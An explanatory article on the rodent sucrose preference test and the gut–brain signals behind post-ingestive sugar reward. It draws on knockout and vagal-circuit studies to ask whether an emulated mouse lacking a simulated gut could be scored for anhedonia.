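# Post-ingestive reward and the simulated gut an emulated animal would need for a sucrose preference test

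## The sucrose preference test and why an emulated animal complicates it

In the sucrose preference test, a rat or mouse chooses between a bottle of plain water and a bottle of weak sugar solution. Healthy rodents drink mostly from the sugar bottle. Researchers commonly interpret the absence of this preference as anhedonia, a reduced pleasure or interest in rewards that is a core symptom of depression. If the animal is instead a computer model of a mouse's brain in a simulated cage, and it drinks equally from two simulated bottles, an observer can't tell from the drinking record alone whether it is anhedonic or lacks the signals that make sugar worth choosing. A mouse's liking for sugar depends on its gut as well as its tongue, and a model of a brain need not include a gut.

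### The standard test

The procedure takes little equipment. In the version that UCLA's *Sucrose Preference Test* describes, a mouse first lives with two bottles of water, one on each side of the cage, while staff record how much it drinks. They then fill one bottle with a sweet solution, usually 1–2% sucrose, and measure consumption every 24 hours. They also swap the bottles between left and right, because some animals favour one side of the cage whatever the bottle there contains. The score is the sugar solution's share of everything the animal drank:

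Sucrose preference (%) = sucrose solution drunk ÷ (sucrose solution drunk + water drunk) × 100

A mouse that drinks 3 ml of sugar solution and 1 ml of water scores 75%. One that drinks 2 ml of each scores 50%, as would an animal that could not tell the bottles apart. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, explain that the score is a share of total intake because animals differ in how much they drink overall, for instance because of their weight.

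Test protocols vary between laboratories. *Reliability of sucrose preference testing* (Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski, 2024) pooled 183 experiments on stressed rats. A 1% solution was by far the most common, but concentrations ranged from 0.2% to 30%, and tests lasted from 15 minutes to 8 days. Mouse protocols differ too. *Treatment of Mitochondrial Disturbances due to Early Life Adversity in Mice* left the bottles in place for 72 hours and switched their positions daily. Duration matters here because swallowed sugar has little time to affect the animal's choices in a 15-minute test, but plenty in a test of several days.

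No single score marks the onset of anhedonia. Most studies compare a treated group with a control group, and some set a cut-off. In the mouse experiments of *The neuronal insulin sensitizer dicholine succinate reduces stress-induced depressive traits*, the researchers counted stressed mice as anhedonic if their sucrose preference was below 65%, because none of the control mice had scored that low. That cut-off came from living mice with stomachs, so it may not show that an emulated mouse without a simulated gut is anhedonic, even if the mouse scores 50%.

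### How drinking less sugar came to mean anhedonia

The test grew out of attempts to produce something like depression in rats. Katz (1982), in *Animal Model of Depression*, put rats through three weeks of severe, unpredictable stress: electric shocks, swims in 4°C water, 40-hour stretches without food or without water, heat, shaking, and reversals of day and night. A day or two after the last stressor, each rat had one drinking tube for 14 hours overnight, filled with either distilled water or a sucrose or saccharin solution at one of various strengths. Stressed and unstressed rats drank roughly the same amount of distilled water, but the stressed rats drank less of the sweet solutions, whether sucrose or saccharin.

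Katz's argument depended on the saccharin result. Sucrose contains calories and saccharin does not, so he reasoned that a change in how the rats regulated their calorie intake could not directly explain a drop in both. A plausible common factor is that rats enjoy both solutions, so he cautiously suggested that the stressed rats had a deficit resembling the loss of pleasure in depression. He considered calories only as a rival explanation to rule out.

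In further experiments Katz also gave most of the rats a separate bottle of tap water, and treated some of them daily with imipramine, an antidepressant. Unstressed rats drank 43.8 ml of saccharin solution on average, stressed rats 14.0 ml, and stressed rats on imipramine 20.8 ml, a partial recovery. Katz was already using the second bottle that Gencturk and Unal credit to a later group. He did not report saccharin's share of the total, but his group averages for the two bottles work out at about 68% for the unstressed rats and 48% for the stressed ones. The animals behind the original idea of a hedonic deficit therefore drank much as the hypothetical emulated mouse does, though each group had only six rats. Stressed rats also drank much less than unstressed rats when the tube held distilled water instead of saccharin, 15.8 ml against 32.1 ml, which is a good reason to score the share rather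 than the volume.

The modern form of the test owes more to the psychologist Paul Willner. In *The chronic mild stress (CMS) model of depression*, Willner (2016) recalls a 1986 laboratory meeting at which his group listed everything that might go wrong if an incompetent technician looked after the animals: bottles would leak into the bedding, food would run out, lights would fail and the room would be noisy. The group then subjected rats to all of this without a break. They dropped Katz's harsher methods partly for ethical reasons and partly because of a new British law on animal experiments. Over 5–9 weeks, the rats' preference for weak sucrose or saccharin solutions gradually fell, and 2–4 weeks of a tricyclic antidepressant restored their preference for sucrose. By Willner's count, 180 laboratories published 230 papers using the procedure in 2015 alone.

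Researchers accepted the reading partly because animals recover slowly on antidepressants, which also take weeks to relieve depression in people. The rest of the case, as Willner sets it out, depends on two assumptions. One is that stress blunts an animal's response to rewards in general, not just to sweet tastes. He cites experiments in which stressed animals needed stronger electrical brain stimulation to find it rewarding, and others in which they were worse at learning to favour a place where they had received a reward such as a drug. He calls the point uncontroversial, which seems too strong, because *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* (Markov, 2022) cites work in which stress reduced rats' sucrose drinking but did not change their responses to brain stimulation.

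The other assumption is that sucrose drinking measures sensitivity to reward. According to Berrio and colleagues, researchers assume that an animal's preference for the sweet solution is proportional to the pleasure of drinking it. Critics have doubted this even for ordinary rodents, whose hunger and thirst also affect the score. The word "pleasure" is also ambiguous. Gencturk and Unal distinguish consummatory anhedonia, a weaker enjoyment of the reward once the animal has it, from motivational anhedonia, a weaker drive to get it. An animal in the test has to approach a bottle and then keep drinking from it, so a low score could reflect either.

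Despite these doubts, the classic experiments had the advantage that both the stressed and the unstressed rats had working tongues, intestines, livers and nerves. A missing digestive system therefore couldn't explain a difference in their scores. The obvious comparison for an emulated mouse is with living mice, but it may differ from them in many ways besides mood, such as lacking a digestive system.

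### From sugar to brain by tongue and by gut

Sugar affects the brain by two routes. The familiar one starts on the tongue, where certain cells in the taste buds carry a receptor for sweet substances. When sugar activates the receptor, calcium rises inside the cell, its voltage shifts, and it releases ATP, a molecule that passes the signal to the taste nerves (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021, *Sweet Taste Is Complex*). These nerves run to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a group of cells in the brainstem. In humans, the signal then travels through the thalamus to the insular cortex, according to *Comprehensive New Insights into Sweet Taste Transmission Mechanisms and Detection Methods*. All of this can happen while the liquid is still in the mouth.

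The other route begins when the animal swallows. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) describes its stages. In the stomach, nerve endings in the muscular wall respond to stretch, which indicates roughly how much has arrived. But water stretches the wall as much as the same volume of sugar solution does, so an animal cannot learn from stretch which bottle held the sugar.

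The solution passes from the stomach into the small intestine, where enzymes split sucrose into glucose and fructose. Glucose enters the cells of the intestinal lining almost entirely through SGLT1, a protein that both transports and senses glucose. Fructose enters through a different carrier. Enteroendocrine cells, which are scattered through the lining and make up less than 1% of its cells, release hormones in response to nutrients. Some also signal directly to nearby nerve endings.

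Sugar that crosses the gut lining enters the blood of the portal vein, which carries it to the liver. From there it circulates to the other organs, including the brain. This path also has sensors: nerve endings in the portal vein and liver, and cells in the brain that respond to the body's nutritional state. The gut's hormones travel in the same blood. So part of the gut's influence on the brain is chemical and does not need a nerve.

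Much of the neural signalling goes through the vagus nerve, which links the brainstem to the organs of the chest and abdomen. Iba, Kitano and Iwasaki (2025) report in *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* that sensory fibres, called vagal afferents, make up about 75–90% of the nerve, so it mostly carries signals from the body to the brain. The fibres from the gut end mainly in the caudal, or rear, part (cNST) of the nucleus of the solitary tract, the same nucleus through which taste signals enter the brain.

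Berthoud and colleagues describe the relation between the two routes as a form of conditioning, in which taste and smell act as cues and the later arrival of nutrients in the gut acts as the reward. The animal comes to prefer flavours that have reliably predicted nutrients. Post-ingestive reward is the reinforcing effect of a nutrient after the animal has swallowed it, apart from its taste. This effect can be enough to create a preference on its own, since mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sucrose. It is harder to say how much it adds to an ordinary test score, because the solution is so weak. Three millilitres at 1% contain only about 30 milligrams of sugar.

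### Emulation, simulation and embodiment

Whether a model of a mouse has any of this machinery depends on what its builders tried to copy. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation produces outputs that match its target's when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal processes may be quite different. An emulation produces matching outputs by implementing the target's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

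Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. Similarly, a program that picks bottles at random, with a 75% chance of choosing sugar, will average 75% on the sucrose preference test, the same score as a contented mouse, without modelling anything inside the mouse.

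An emulation in this sense can still leave out the body. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, so a model could qualify with no intestine, liver or bloodstream. It could even lack the vagal afferents, because the cell bodies of these fibres lie in ganglia outside the brain, and a map of the brain alone would include only the ends that reach the brainstem. The report leaves open whether a faithful emulation needs the entire body or can model the brain in isolation.

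The usual remedy is embodiment, which means connecting the brain model to a simulated or robotic body that supplies its inputs and carries out its outputs, mostly movement. The inputs Zanichelli and colleagues list include light and sound, as well as hormones and other signal molecules from the body. A builder could most easily neglect these bodily signals. A simulated mouse with legs, whiskers and a tongue would look embodied, and it could walk to a bottle, lick it and complete the sucrose preference test without receiving any signals from a gut.

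The emulated mouse remains a thought experiment. In September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Mouse emulation was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and brain models of all species mostly left out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond.

### False alarm and false reassurance

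An observer who applies the standard reading to an emulated mouse can make two opposite errors. One is a false alarm, in which the observer attributes a low score to low mood when the cause is missing physiology. The mouse at the start of this section, which split its drinking evenly, is a likely example. The other is false reassurance, in which the mouse scores, say, 80% and the observer wrongly concludes that it is well.

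The false alarm can lead to practical mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues list rapid testing of psychiatric treatments among the hopes for brain emulation. A laboratory that tried an antidepressant on an emulated mouse with no intestine might see no recovery in its sucrose preference and discard a drug that works, because an antidepressant can't replace the missing intestine. Someone concerned for the animal's welfare might likewise try to treat a misery it never had.

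False reassurance is harder to catch, because a normal score gives nobody a reason to look further. The random bottle-picker above would pass, and a genuine emulation might too if its sweet-taste circuits drive licking more or less automatically, whatever the state of the rest of its brain. Even in a living animal, the score covers only part of what depression involves. A person can meet the criteria through depressed mood without anhedonia, and Markov doubts that researchers can assess depressed mood in animals, though they may be able to assess anhedonia.

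Adding a better gut to the model would help with the false alarm but not with false reassurance. If an emulated mouse ignored sugar, an engineer could be tempted to raise the value the model assigns to sweetness until the score looked normal, which would replace a false alarm with false reassurance. The mouse would then pass the test even though it still lacked a gut and its mood was still unknown.

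## Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sucrose

In 2008 a group at Duke University reported that mice genetically altered to taste little or no sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water. These mice, which have a working gut, are roughly the opposite of an emulated mouse with a simulated tongue and no gut. The result is a good reason to suspect that an emulated mouse might need a gut to pass the sucrose preference test. It doesn't establish that, because the experimenters disrupted sweet taste and left the gut working, and because the sugar solution in this kind of training is far stronger than the 1–2% solution that mood researchers use.

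### How sweet taste works and how to remove it

The sweet receptor on the tongue is a pair of proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Its signal needs a channel called TRPM5 to reach the taste nerve. A rise in calcium inside the taste cell opens this channel, and the positive ions that flow in shift the cell's voltage enough for it to release ATP (Philippaert, Pironet and colleagues, 2017, *Steviol glycosides enhance pancreatic beta-cell function and taste sensation*).

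Geneticists can break this chain at the receptor or further down. A mouse without the gene for T1R3 has no complete sweet receptor. It also loses umami, the savoury taste of glutamate, because T1R3 forms half of the umami receptor too, but it can still taste bitterness. A mouse without the gene for TRPM5 keeps its receptors, but the signal stops partway. Sweet, umami and bitter signals all pass through TRPM5, so this knockout (an animal with a deleted gene) loses most or all of its sensitivity to all three.

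Both deletions affect tissues beyond the tongue. The insulin-producing cells of the pancreas and hormone-releasing cells in the gut contain TRPM5, and mice without TRPM5 release less insulin in response to glucose. Murovets, Bachmanov and Zolotarev (2015), in *Impaired Glucose Metabolism in Mice Lacking the Tas1r3 Taste Receptor Gene*, found that T1R3 knockouts also cleared glucose from their blood more slowly than normal mice. Sweet-blind mice therefore handle sugar poorly as well as failing to taste it, which complicates comparisons with normal mice. But the sweet receptor also occurs in the gut, so if a T1R3 knockout still learns from swallowed sugar, its gut or some later stage must be detecting the sugar in another way.

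### How sweet-blind the knockouts are

Researchers disagree about whether Trpm5 knockouts can taste sweetness. *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues, 2012) cites one study that found no response to sweet substances in the animals' taste nerves and another that found a greatly weakened one. Murovets and colleagues cite recordings from several kinds of knockout, including Trpm5, in which a taste nerve's response to sucrose fell by roughly 80% but its response to glucose fell by only 40%. A related channel, TRPM4, may account for some of the remaining response. According to Neuroscience News' *How do we Taste Sugar, Bacon and Coffee?*, normal taste signalling requires both channels, and mice without TRPM5 can still detect tastes, but less well.

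Less of the signal seems to remain in the brainstem. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (2023) reports recordings from neurons that become active while a mouse licks glucose. Their response averaged 3.8 standard deviations in normal mice and 0.6 in Trpm5 knockouts, and long experience with glucose did not fully restore it in the knockouts.

Behavioural tests can separate taste from digestion if they are short enough. In a brief-access test, a mouse gets a few seconds at each solution, too little time for the gut to affect licking much. Murovets and colleagues found that normal mice licked faster as sucrose concentration rose, while T1R3 knockouts licked every solution, up to about 32%, at the rate they licked water. *Sugar-induced cephalic-phase insulin release is mediated by a T1r2+T1r3-independent taste transduction pathway* reports the same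 pattern. In five seconds, normal mice licked strong sugar solutions 30–35 times and water 8–12 times, while T1R3 knockouts licked both at the same low rate.

However, a mouse may detect a substance without being drawn to it. Delay, Hernandez and colleagues (2006), in *Sucrose and monosodium glutamate taste thresholds and discrimination ability*, found that the weakest sucrose solution T1R3 knockouts could detect was nearly the same as for normal mice. The remaining half of the receptor might explain this. *Sodium-dependent glucose co-transport proteins (SGLTs) are not involved in human glucose taste* (2024) argues that deleting both halves eliminates all taste sensitivity to sweeteners, including glucose.

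Yet mice without either half still licked slightly more as sucrose got stronger in *Neural Isolation of the Olfactory Bulbs Severely Impairs Taste-Guided Behavior* (Inui-Yamamoto, Blonde and colleagues, 2020). They stopped doing so after surgeons cut the connections between the olfactory bulbs, which handle smell, and the rest of the brain, which suggests they had been smelling the sugar. But the operation also made normal mice much less eager for sucrose, so it may have done more than stop them smelling it.

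In the learning experiments, whether a knockout mouse is initially attracted to sugar matters more than whether it can detect it. If the mouse starts out indifferent to sugar and later prefers it, something that happened after swallowing probably gave the sugar its value, even if the mouse could always faintly sense it in the mouth.

### The 2008 experiment

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied Trpm5 knockout mice in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes the procedure. In the first test, the knockouts showed no preference between sucrose and water, while normal mice strongly preferred sucrose. The researchers then gave both groups alternating access to water and sucrose for six days. The knockouts came to drink significantly more sucrose than water.

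The same laboratory described the training in detail in 2012, when Oliveira-Maia and colleagues used an adapted version. Before each session, the mice went 20–22 hours without food or water. The experimenters first offered two bottles of water to see which side of the cage each mouse preferred. From then on, they always put water on the preferred side and sucrose on the other, so that a side preference could not be mistaken for a preference for sucrose. After a ten-minute choice test, each mouse had one bottle a day for 30 minutes, with sucrose on the first, third and fifth days and water on the days between. The mice then had another ten-minute choice test, with each liquid on its usual side.

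In that final test, seven knockouts that had undergone only a sham brain operation made 76% of their licks at the sucrose bottle. In another group of seven, whose brain activity the researchers were recording, five came to favour sucrose and two did not. A second laboratory got similar averages with a related procedure. Domingos and colleagues (2013) report in *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* that two control groups of trained Trpm5 knockouts chose the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time.

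The 2008 study also ran the training with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Normal mice drank more sucralose than water, and the knockouts did not. This suggests that the knockouts' preference for sucrose did not come from residual sweet taste, but it is not conclusive, because any residual taste may respond only to sugars. Von Molitor and colleagues describe T1R2 or T1R3 knockouts that retained a small response to concentrated sugars and none to calorie-free sweeteners.

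Timing provides better evidence. In *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, a report on the study, Graber says that the sweet-blind mice came to prefer the sugar water within about ten minutes. Normal mice show a preference in seconds, so the delay is what one would expect if the sweet-blind mice had to swallow the sugar first. The choice tests in the 2012 version lasted only ten minutes, so sugar swallowed during the test had little time to guide the animal, and a trained knockout mouse must have chosen largely from memory.

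De Araujo and colleagues then measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, a forebrain region involved in reward. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that the region usually receives when an animal gets something palatable. Both sucrose and sucralose raised dopamine in normal mice, but only sucrose did in the knockouts. Single neurons in the same region also became more sensitive to calorie intake in animals that could not taste the sugar. So swallowed sugar acts on some of the same circuitry as a pleasant taste, which makes "reward" a reasonable word for the effect. A dopamine measurement can't show whether the mice felt any pleasure.

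### Finding the right bottle

Swallowed sugar may be rewarding, but a mouse needs some way to tell which bottle it came from. Normal mice can use sweetness, but the knockouts in the Duke training used position. When Oliveira-Maia and colleagues retested the seven trained mice over four days and swapped the bottles daily, the sucrose share fell from 76% to 58%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. This drop also counts against an undetected ability to taste sweetness as the explanation for the preference, since a mouse that could taste the sugar and had learned to value it should have followed it to the other side.

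The standard sucrose preference test includes the same swap, which removes the cue that the Duke knockouts depended on. A mouse with a working gut and a healthy appetite for sugar could score close to 50% because it had no quick way to recognise the sucrose bottle. The review *Dietary sugars* suggests that the training sessions were probably too short for the knockouts to develop a preference for sucrose itself.

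In tests that last a day or more, a mouse has time to relearn the positions and may find other cues. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* lists smell, texture and gut sensations among the cues that could help an animal recognise a sugar solution over 48 hours. Texture is a plausible cue at high concentrations, because a 27% solution is noticeably thicker than water, but at 1% the difference is slight.

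Inui-Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether smell contributes to the preference in 23-hour trials. Among mice without either half of the sweet receptor, those with disconnected olfactory bulbs preferred 2% and 8% sucrose less than those with intact bulbs did. At 16% and 32%, the operation made no difference. Smell therefore seems to help when the solution is weak, but sweet-blind mice can manage without it when the solution is strong. The researchers suggest that at high concentrations the mice can use any remaining cues in the mouth, and even bottle position.

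A mouse can also register the reward but fail to connect it with a bottle. Oliveira-Maia and colleagues damaged the upper part of the insular cortex, which processes taste and signals from the internal organs, in six Trpm5 knockouts. During training, with one bottle at a time, these mice drank more sucrose than water, as sham-operated mice did. In the final choice between the bottles, they made only 42% of their licks at the sucrose bottle. They could still find a hidden platform in a water maze, so their general sense of place was intact.

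The insular neurons of undamaged knockouts also changed with learning. In the five mice that learned, the share of recorded neurons that responded to only one of the two liquids rose by about 30 percentage points, while in the two that didn't learn it fell slightly. An earlier study in rats found no such effect of insular damage when the animals could use a distinctive flavour as a cue, so the damage may matter only for some cues or some parts of the insula. The lesioned mice still suggest that a complete simulated gut would not guarantee a normal score if the emulated animal could not link each bottle to the effects of drinking from it.

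### Calories are not the whole explanation

De Araujo and colleagues attributed the learned preference to the calories in sucrose. Later work with the same knockouts suggests that the kind of nutrient matters too. Ren, Ferreira and colleagues (2010), in *Nutrient selection in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, compared glucose with serine, an amino acid. The knockouts preferred glucose, and the more glucose their bodies burned, the more they consumed. Glucose delivered straight into the stomach also released more dopamine than serine did.

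Anthony Sclafani and Karen Ackroff's paper *Flavor preference conditioning by different sugars in sweet ageusic Trpm5 knockout mice* (2015) notes that in 24-hour tests Trpm5 knockouts develop a strong preference for glucose, a mild one for galactose and none for fructose. All three sugars supply about the same energy per gram, so calories alone cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that SGLT1 carries glucose and galactose but not fructose.

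Sclafani and Ackroff then used flavour conditioning, in which an animal comes to prefer a flavour because a nutrient reached its gut along with it. On alternate days the mice drank an 8% sugar solution with one flavour, such as grape, and water with another, such as cherry. They then chose between the two flavours, both in water. The knockouts chose the glucose-paired flavour more than 80% of the time, and did the same for galactose. Galactose had produced only a mild preference in the ordinary 24-hour tests, so a clear flavour cue may have helped the mice act on a reward they had trouble linking to a particular bottle.

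Roughly half of sucrose is fructose, so if fructose adds nothing to a sweet-blind mouse's preference, the effective dose in a 1% sucrose solution is only about 0.5% glucose.

### The weakest solution that works

Oliveira-Maia and colleagues trained their mice with 0.8 M sucrose, which is about 27% sugar (weight per volume) and 14–27 times as strong as the 1–2% solution usually used in a mood test. The mice's success at that strength is little evidence of whether they would learn to prefer sucrose at 1–2%.

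Murovets and colleagues gave T1R3 knockouts and normal mice 48-hour choices between water and sucrose at six strengths. The animals had unlimited food, and the researchers swapped the tubes after 24 hours, so the conditions were closer to those of a mood test than the Duke training was. Normal mice preferred sucrose even at the weakest strength, about 1%, and their preference peaked at about 2%. The 12 knockouts were indifferent at 1%, 2% and 4%, and preferred sucrose from about 8% upwards.

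Other experiments mostly fit this pattern. Philippaert and colleagues found no preference for 1% sucrose in Trpm5 knockouts. In *Allelic variation of the Tas1r3 taste receptor gene affects sweet taste responsiveness*, T1R3 knockouts with a different genetic background had a weaker preference than normal mice at 1–4% but an equal one at 8–16%. That weaker preference and the smell results of Inui-Yamamoto and colleagues both suggest that some sweet-blind mice may do better than chance with weak solutions.

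A reasonable estimate is therefore that inexperienced T1R3 knockouts begin to prefer sucrose at a concentration between 4% and 8% in a two-day test. This range doesn't measure the gut's own sensitivity. Murovets and colleagues say that both taste and post-ingestive effects could contribute to their knockouts' preference for strong sucrose, and mice with a better cue or more training might prefer weaker solutions. None of these experiments shows whether a sweet-blind mouse could learn to prefer 1–2% sucrose after, for instance, a week of training with a distinctive flavour in the sugar bottle.

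Even so, the gap between normal and sweet-blind mice is largest at the sucrose concentrations mood researchers use. At 2%, normal mice already show their peak preference, while T1R3 knockouts show none. If the gut alone cannot produce a preference at that concentration within two days, then preference in an ordinary test must depend largely on taste, at least at the start.

### Why the result does not show that a gut is necessary

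The Duke experiment shows that sweet taste is not necessary for a learned sucrose preference. It does not show that the gut is necessary, because taste alone might also be enough to produce the preference. Testing whether the gut is necessary requires keeping taste intact and removing the gut's signals.

There is good evidence that taste alone can produce a preference, at least for a while. Normal mice prefer sucralose, which provides no calories, to water. They also lick sugar eagerly within five seconds, before any of it could have reached the intestine. A simulated mouse with a realistic tongue and realistic connections from it to the brain's reward circuits might therefore prefer weak sugar water even without a gut.

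Domingos and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They killed MCH neurons, which are named after the hormone they produce and sit in the hypothalamus, where they become more active when glucose levels rise. In trained Trpm5 knockouts without these neurons, preference for the sucrose side was 50%, compared with 70% and 79% in the two control groups, although one of those comparisons was statistically weak. Losing the neurons seemed to abolish the post-ingestive reward. The researchers then killed the same neurons in mice that could taste. These mice chose sucrose over sucralose only 40% of the time, compared with 77% and 82% in controls, but they still preferred sucrose to water.

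A mouse can apparently lose much of the reward that follows swallowing and still prefer sugar to water in a test. The same mice drank less sucrose than controls when they had free access to it, so the loss affected how much they drank but not their preference. However, they still had an intestine and a vagus nerve, and their blood sugar rose normally after they drank sucrose, so an emulation without a gut would be missing far more than these mice were.

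The dopamine measurements leave it unclear how much the gut adds when taste is intact. According to Scientific American, normal mice in the 2008 study released no more dopamine for sucrose than for sucralose, as though calories added nothing to sweetness. But Domingos and colleagues, also using mice that could taste, found that sucralose barely changed dopamine in the striatum, while sucrose more than doubled it in the control animals. A gutless emulation might show a fairly normal dopamine response to sugar if the 2008 result is right, but would lack most of that response if the later one is, even if it still chose the sugar bottle.

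It is also uncertain how long a preference based on taste alone would last. Every normal mouse in these experiments had lived with a gut and had many chances to learn which flavours precede nutrients. Berthoud and colleagues write that if a food does not reliably predict nutrients, an animal will not come to like it more and may reject it. An emulation copied from an adult brain might start with its learned habits, then gradually lose interest in sugar that never reached a gut. Over a test of several days, this decline could look like the onset of anhedonia.

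A missing gut could also raise an emulated mouse's score. Berthoud and colleagues describe hungry rats with a tube that drains food from the stomach before it can reach the intestine. These rats eat for hours without becoming full. An emulated mouse with a good tongue and no intestine might likewise keep drinking sugar water long after a living mouse would stop, so a high score would be as poor a guide to its mood as a low one.

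## Sugar against sweetener: what the gut detects

A sugar solution both tastes sweet and delivers glucose to the intestine, so a choice between sugar and water cannot separate the effects of taste and gut. A choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener separates them better, because both taste sweet but only one contains sugar. Researchers at Columbia University used this choice to find brainstem neurons that mice need in order to learn from swallowed sugar. When they silenced these neurons, mice did not develop a preference for sugar over sweetener. The same mice still preferred sugar to water, the choice offered in the sucrose preference test.

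### How mice come to prefer sugar to sweetener

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, offered mice a choice between 600 mM glucose (about 11% sugar) and 30 mM acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener. They chose these concentrations because inexperienced mice find the two about equally attractive. The mice had food throughout and were not thirsty, and sensors counted their licks at each spout. At first the nine mice showed little preference on average, though some leaned towards glucose and some towards the sweetener. Their preference shifted markedly towards glucose within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing else.

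Sweet-blind mice, seven Trpm5 knockouts and five lacking both halves of the sweet receptor, also switched. The second group got weaker solutions, 300 mM sucrose and 5 mM acesulfame K, because strong acesulfame K tastes bitter to a mouse that can't taste its sweetness. Any remaining bitterness probably doesn't explain their preference for sucrose, because it would have put them off acesulfame K from the first lick, whereas the preference grew during the test. As in the 2008 Duke experiment, the mice seem to have learned from what happened after they swallowed.

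A mouse with normal taste also needs a way to tell two equally sweet bottles apart. According to Berthoud and colleagues, sugars and sweeteners matched for sweetness still differ in other aspects of flavour, so a mouse can learn which flavour precedes the arrival of glucose.

### Preferring sugar to water without the gut circuit

To find the neurons behind the switch, Tan and colleagues let thirsty mice drink glucose, sweetener or water for 90 minutes, then stained their brains for Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. Glucose produced strong labelling in the cNST, the brainstem area where vagal gut signals arrive, but sweetener and water did not. The same labelling appeared in sweet-blind mice and in mice given glucose through a stomach tube, so it did not depend on taste.

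They then used a genetic method to mark the neurons that were active while a mouse drank glucose, and made those neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from passing on signals. Six mice treated this way preferred sweetener to water on the first day of testing and glucose to water on the second. But on the third and fourth days, when the choice was between glucose and sweetener, they drank nearly equal amounts of each, while normal mice strongly preferred glucose.

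This is the best evidence so far that taste alone can produce a preference for sugar over water. If an emulated mouse with realistic taste circuits scored 50% (no preference), a missing gut signal would be a weak explanation. An observer would have more reason to check the simulated tongue or seriously consider low mood.

The result has limits. The glucose solution was several times stronger than the sugar solutions used in mood research, and the mice chose between it and water for one day. The mice had also drunk glucose for a few hours while the researchers were marking their neurons, before the toxin took effect, so they may have learned something about it then. Their intestines still absorbed sugar, which could have acted on the brain through the blood or other nerves.

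A later experiment from the same laboratory removes some of these doubts. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, silenced a small group of vagal neurons that respond to nutrients in the gut, using a method that did not require the mice to drink glucose first. These mice too failed to develop a preference for sugar over sweetener. But they were no different from controls in a 30-minute choice between water and 200 mM glucose (about 3.6%). This concentration was much closer to the usual 1–2% sucrose, and half an hour gave the mice little time to learn from gut signals.

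The silenced mice in the 2020 study differed from normal mice in how much they drank. A normal mouse drinks about 5 ml of water a day. Adding a bottle of sweetener raises its total intake slightly, and most of that intake comes from the sweet bottle. Adding a bottle of glucose instead raises its total intake greatly. The silenced mice drank glucose the way normal mice drink sweetener, choosing it over water but without the large rise in total intake. Mice without MCH neurons showed much the same pattern. The standard preference score is a share of total intake, so it can miss the change in volume that a missing gut signal causes.

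### Creating a preference without sugar

Tan and colleagues also activated the circuit artificially. About 85% of the glucose-activated neurons in the cNST express the gene proenkephalin, and the researchers used this gene to give the neurons an engineered receptor that excites them when the drug clozapine is present. The mice then chose between cherry and grape drinks, one with twice as much sweetener as the other, and took 18% of their intake from the less sweet one.

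For the next four days the mice had one bottle at a time, the sweeter drink on some days and the less sweet drink plus clozapine on the others. In the tests that followed, the less sweet drink's share rose to 61%. In control mice without the engineered receptor it rose only from 19% to 21%, so the mice were not attracted to clozapine itself. Tan and colleagues overstate the change by calling it a complete switch, because the mice still took nearly two-fifths of their intake from the sweeter bottle. But activity in these neurons had clearly created a preference without any sugar in the gut.

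This means that an emulated brain may not need a detailed intestine if it receives suitable input at the brainstem. The input would have to depend on what the animal drank, because a constant signal would not help the animal tell one bottle from the other. In the experiment, the input did depend on this, because the drug was in the drink.

### From sucrose to a nerve signal

In a normal mouse, the input begins once digestion has freed glucose from sucrose. SGLT1 carries the glucose, together with sodium ions, into the cells of the gut lining. According to the review *The metabolic impact of small intestinal nutrient sensing*, the sodium's positive charge shifts the voltage of a hormone-releasing cell, which opens calcium channels, and the incoming calcium makes the cell release its stored chemicals. Sugars that SGLT1 carries but the body can't use also trigger the release, so the cell does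 not have to burn the glucose.

Some of these cells, called neuropod cells, form synapses with vagal fibres. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, tested whether vagal neurons need neuropod cells to respond to sugar. Of 59 vagal neurons grown alone in a dish, 98% did not respond to glucose, sucralose or a starch-derived carbohydrate. When they grew vagal neurons together with neuropod cells, glucose produced electrical currents in many of the connected neurons. In anaesthetised mice, silencing the neuropod cells with light abolished the vagus nerve's response to sucrose in the intestine.

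Both laboratories found that the response depends on SGLT1. Tan and colleagues washed a stretch of intestine with phlorizin, a chemical that blocks SGLT1, and the response of glucose-sensitive vagal neurons fell by about 71%. Repeated testing without the blocker reduced it by about 25%. Li and colleagues removed the SGLT1 gene from mice. No vagal neurons in these mice responded to sugar in the gut, although responses to fat were normal.

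Only a small part of the vagus seems to be involved. Tan and colleagues imaged 4,803 vagal neurons while sending a 10-second pulse of 500 mM glucose through the intestine, and 205 (about 4%) responded. Among neurons they had traced to the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, about 20% responded. Sweetener activated fewer than 1% of the glucose-responsive neurons.

The short pulse mattered because concentrated solutions also draw water across the gut wall, and some vagal neurons respond to that whatever the solution contains. With a one-minute pulse, about a quarter of the neurons that responded to glucose also responded to mannitol, a sugar alcohol used to control for concentration.

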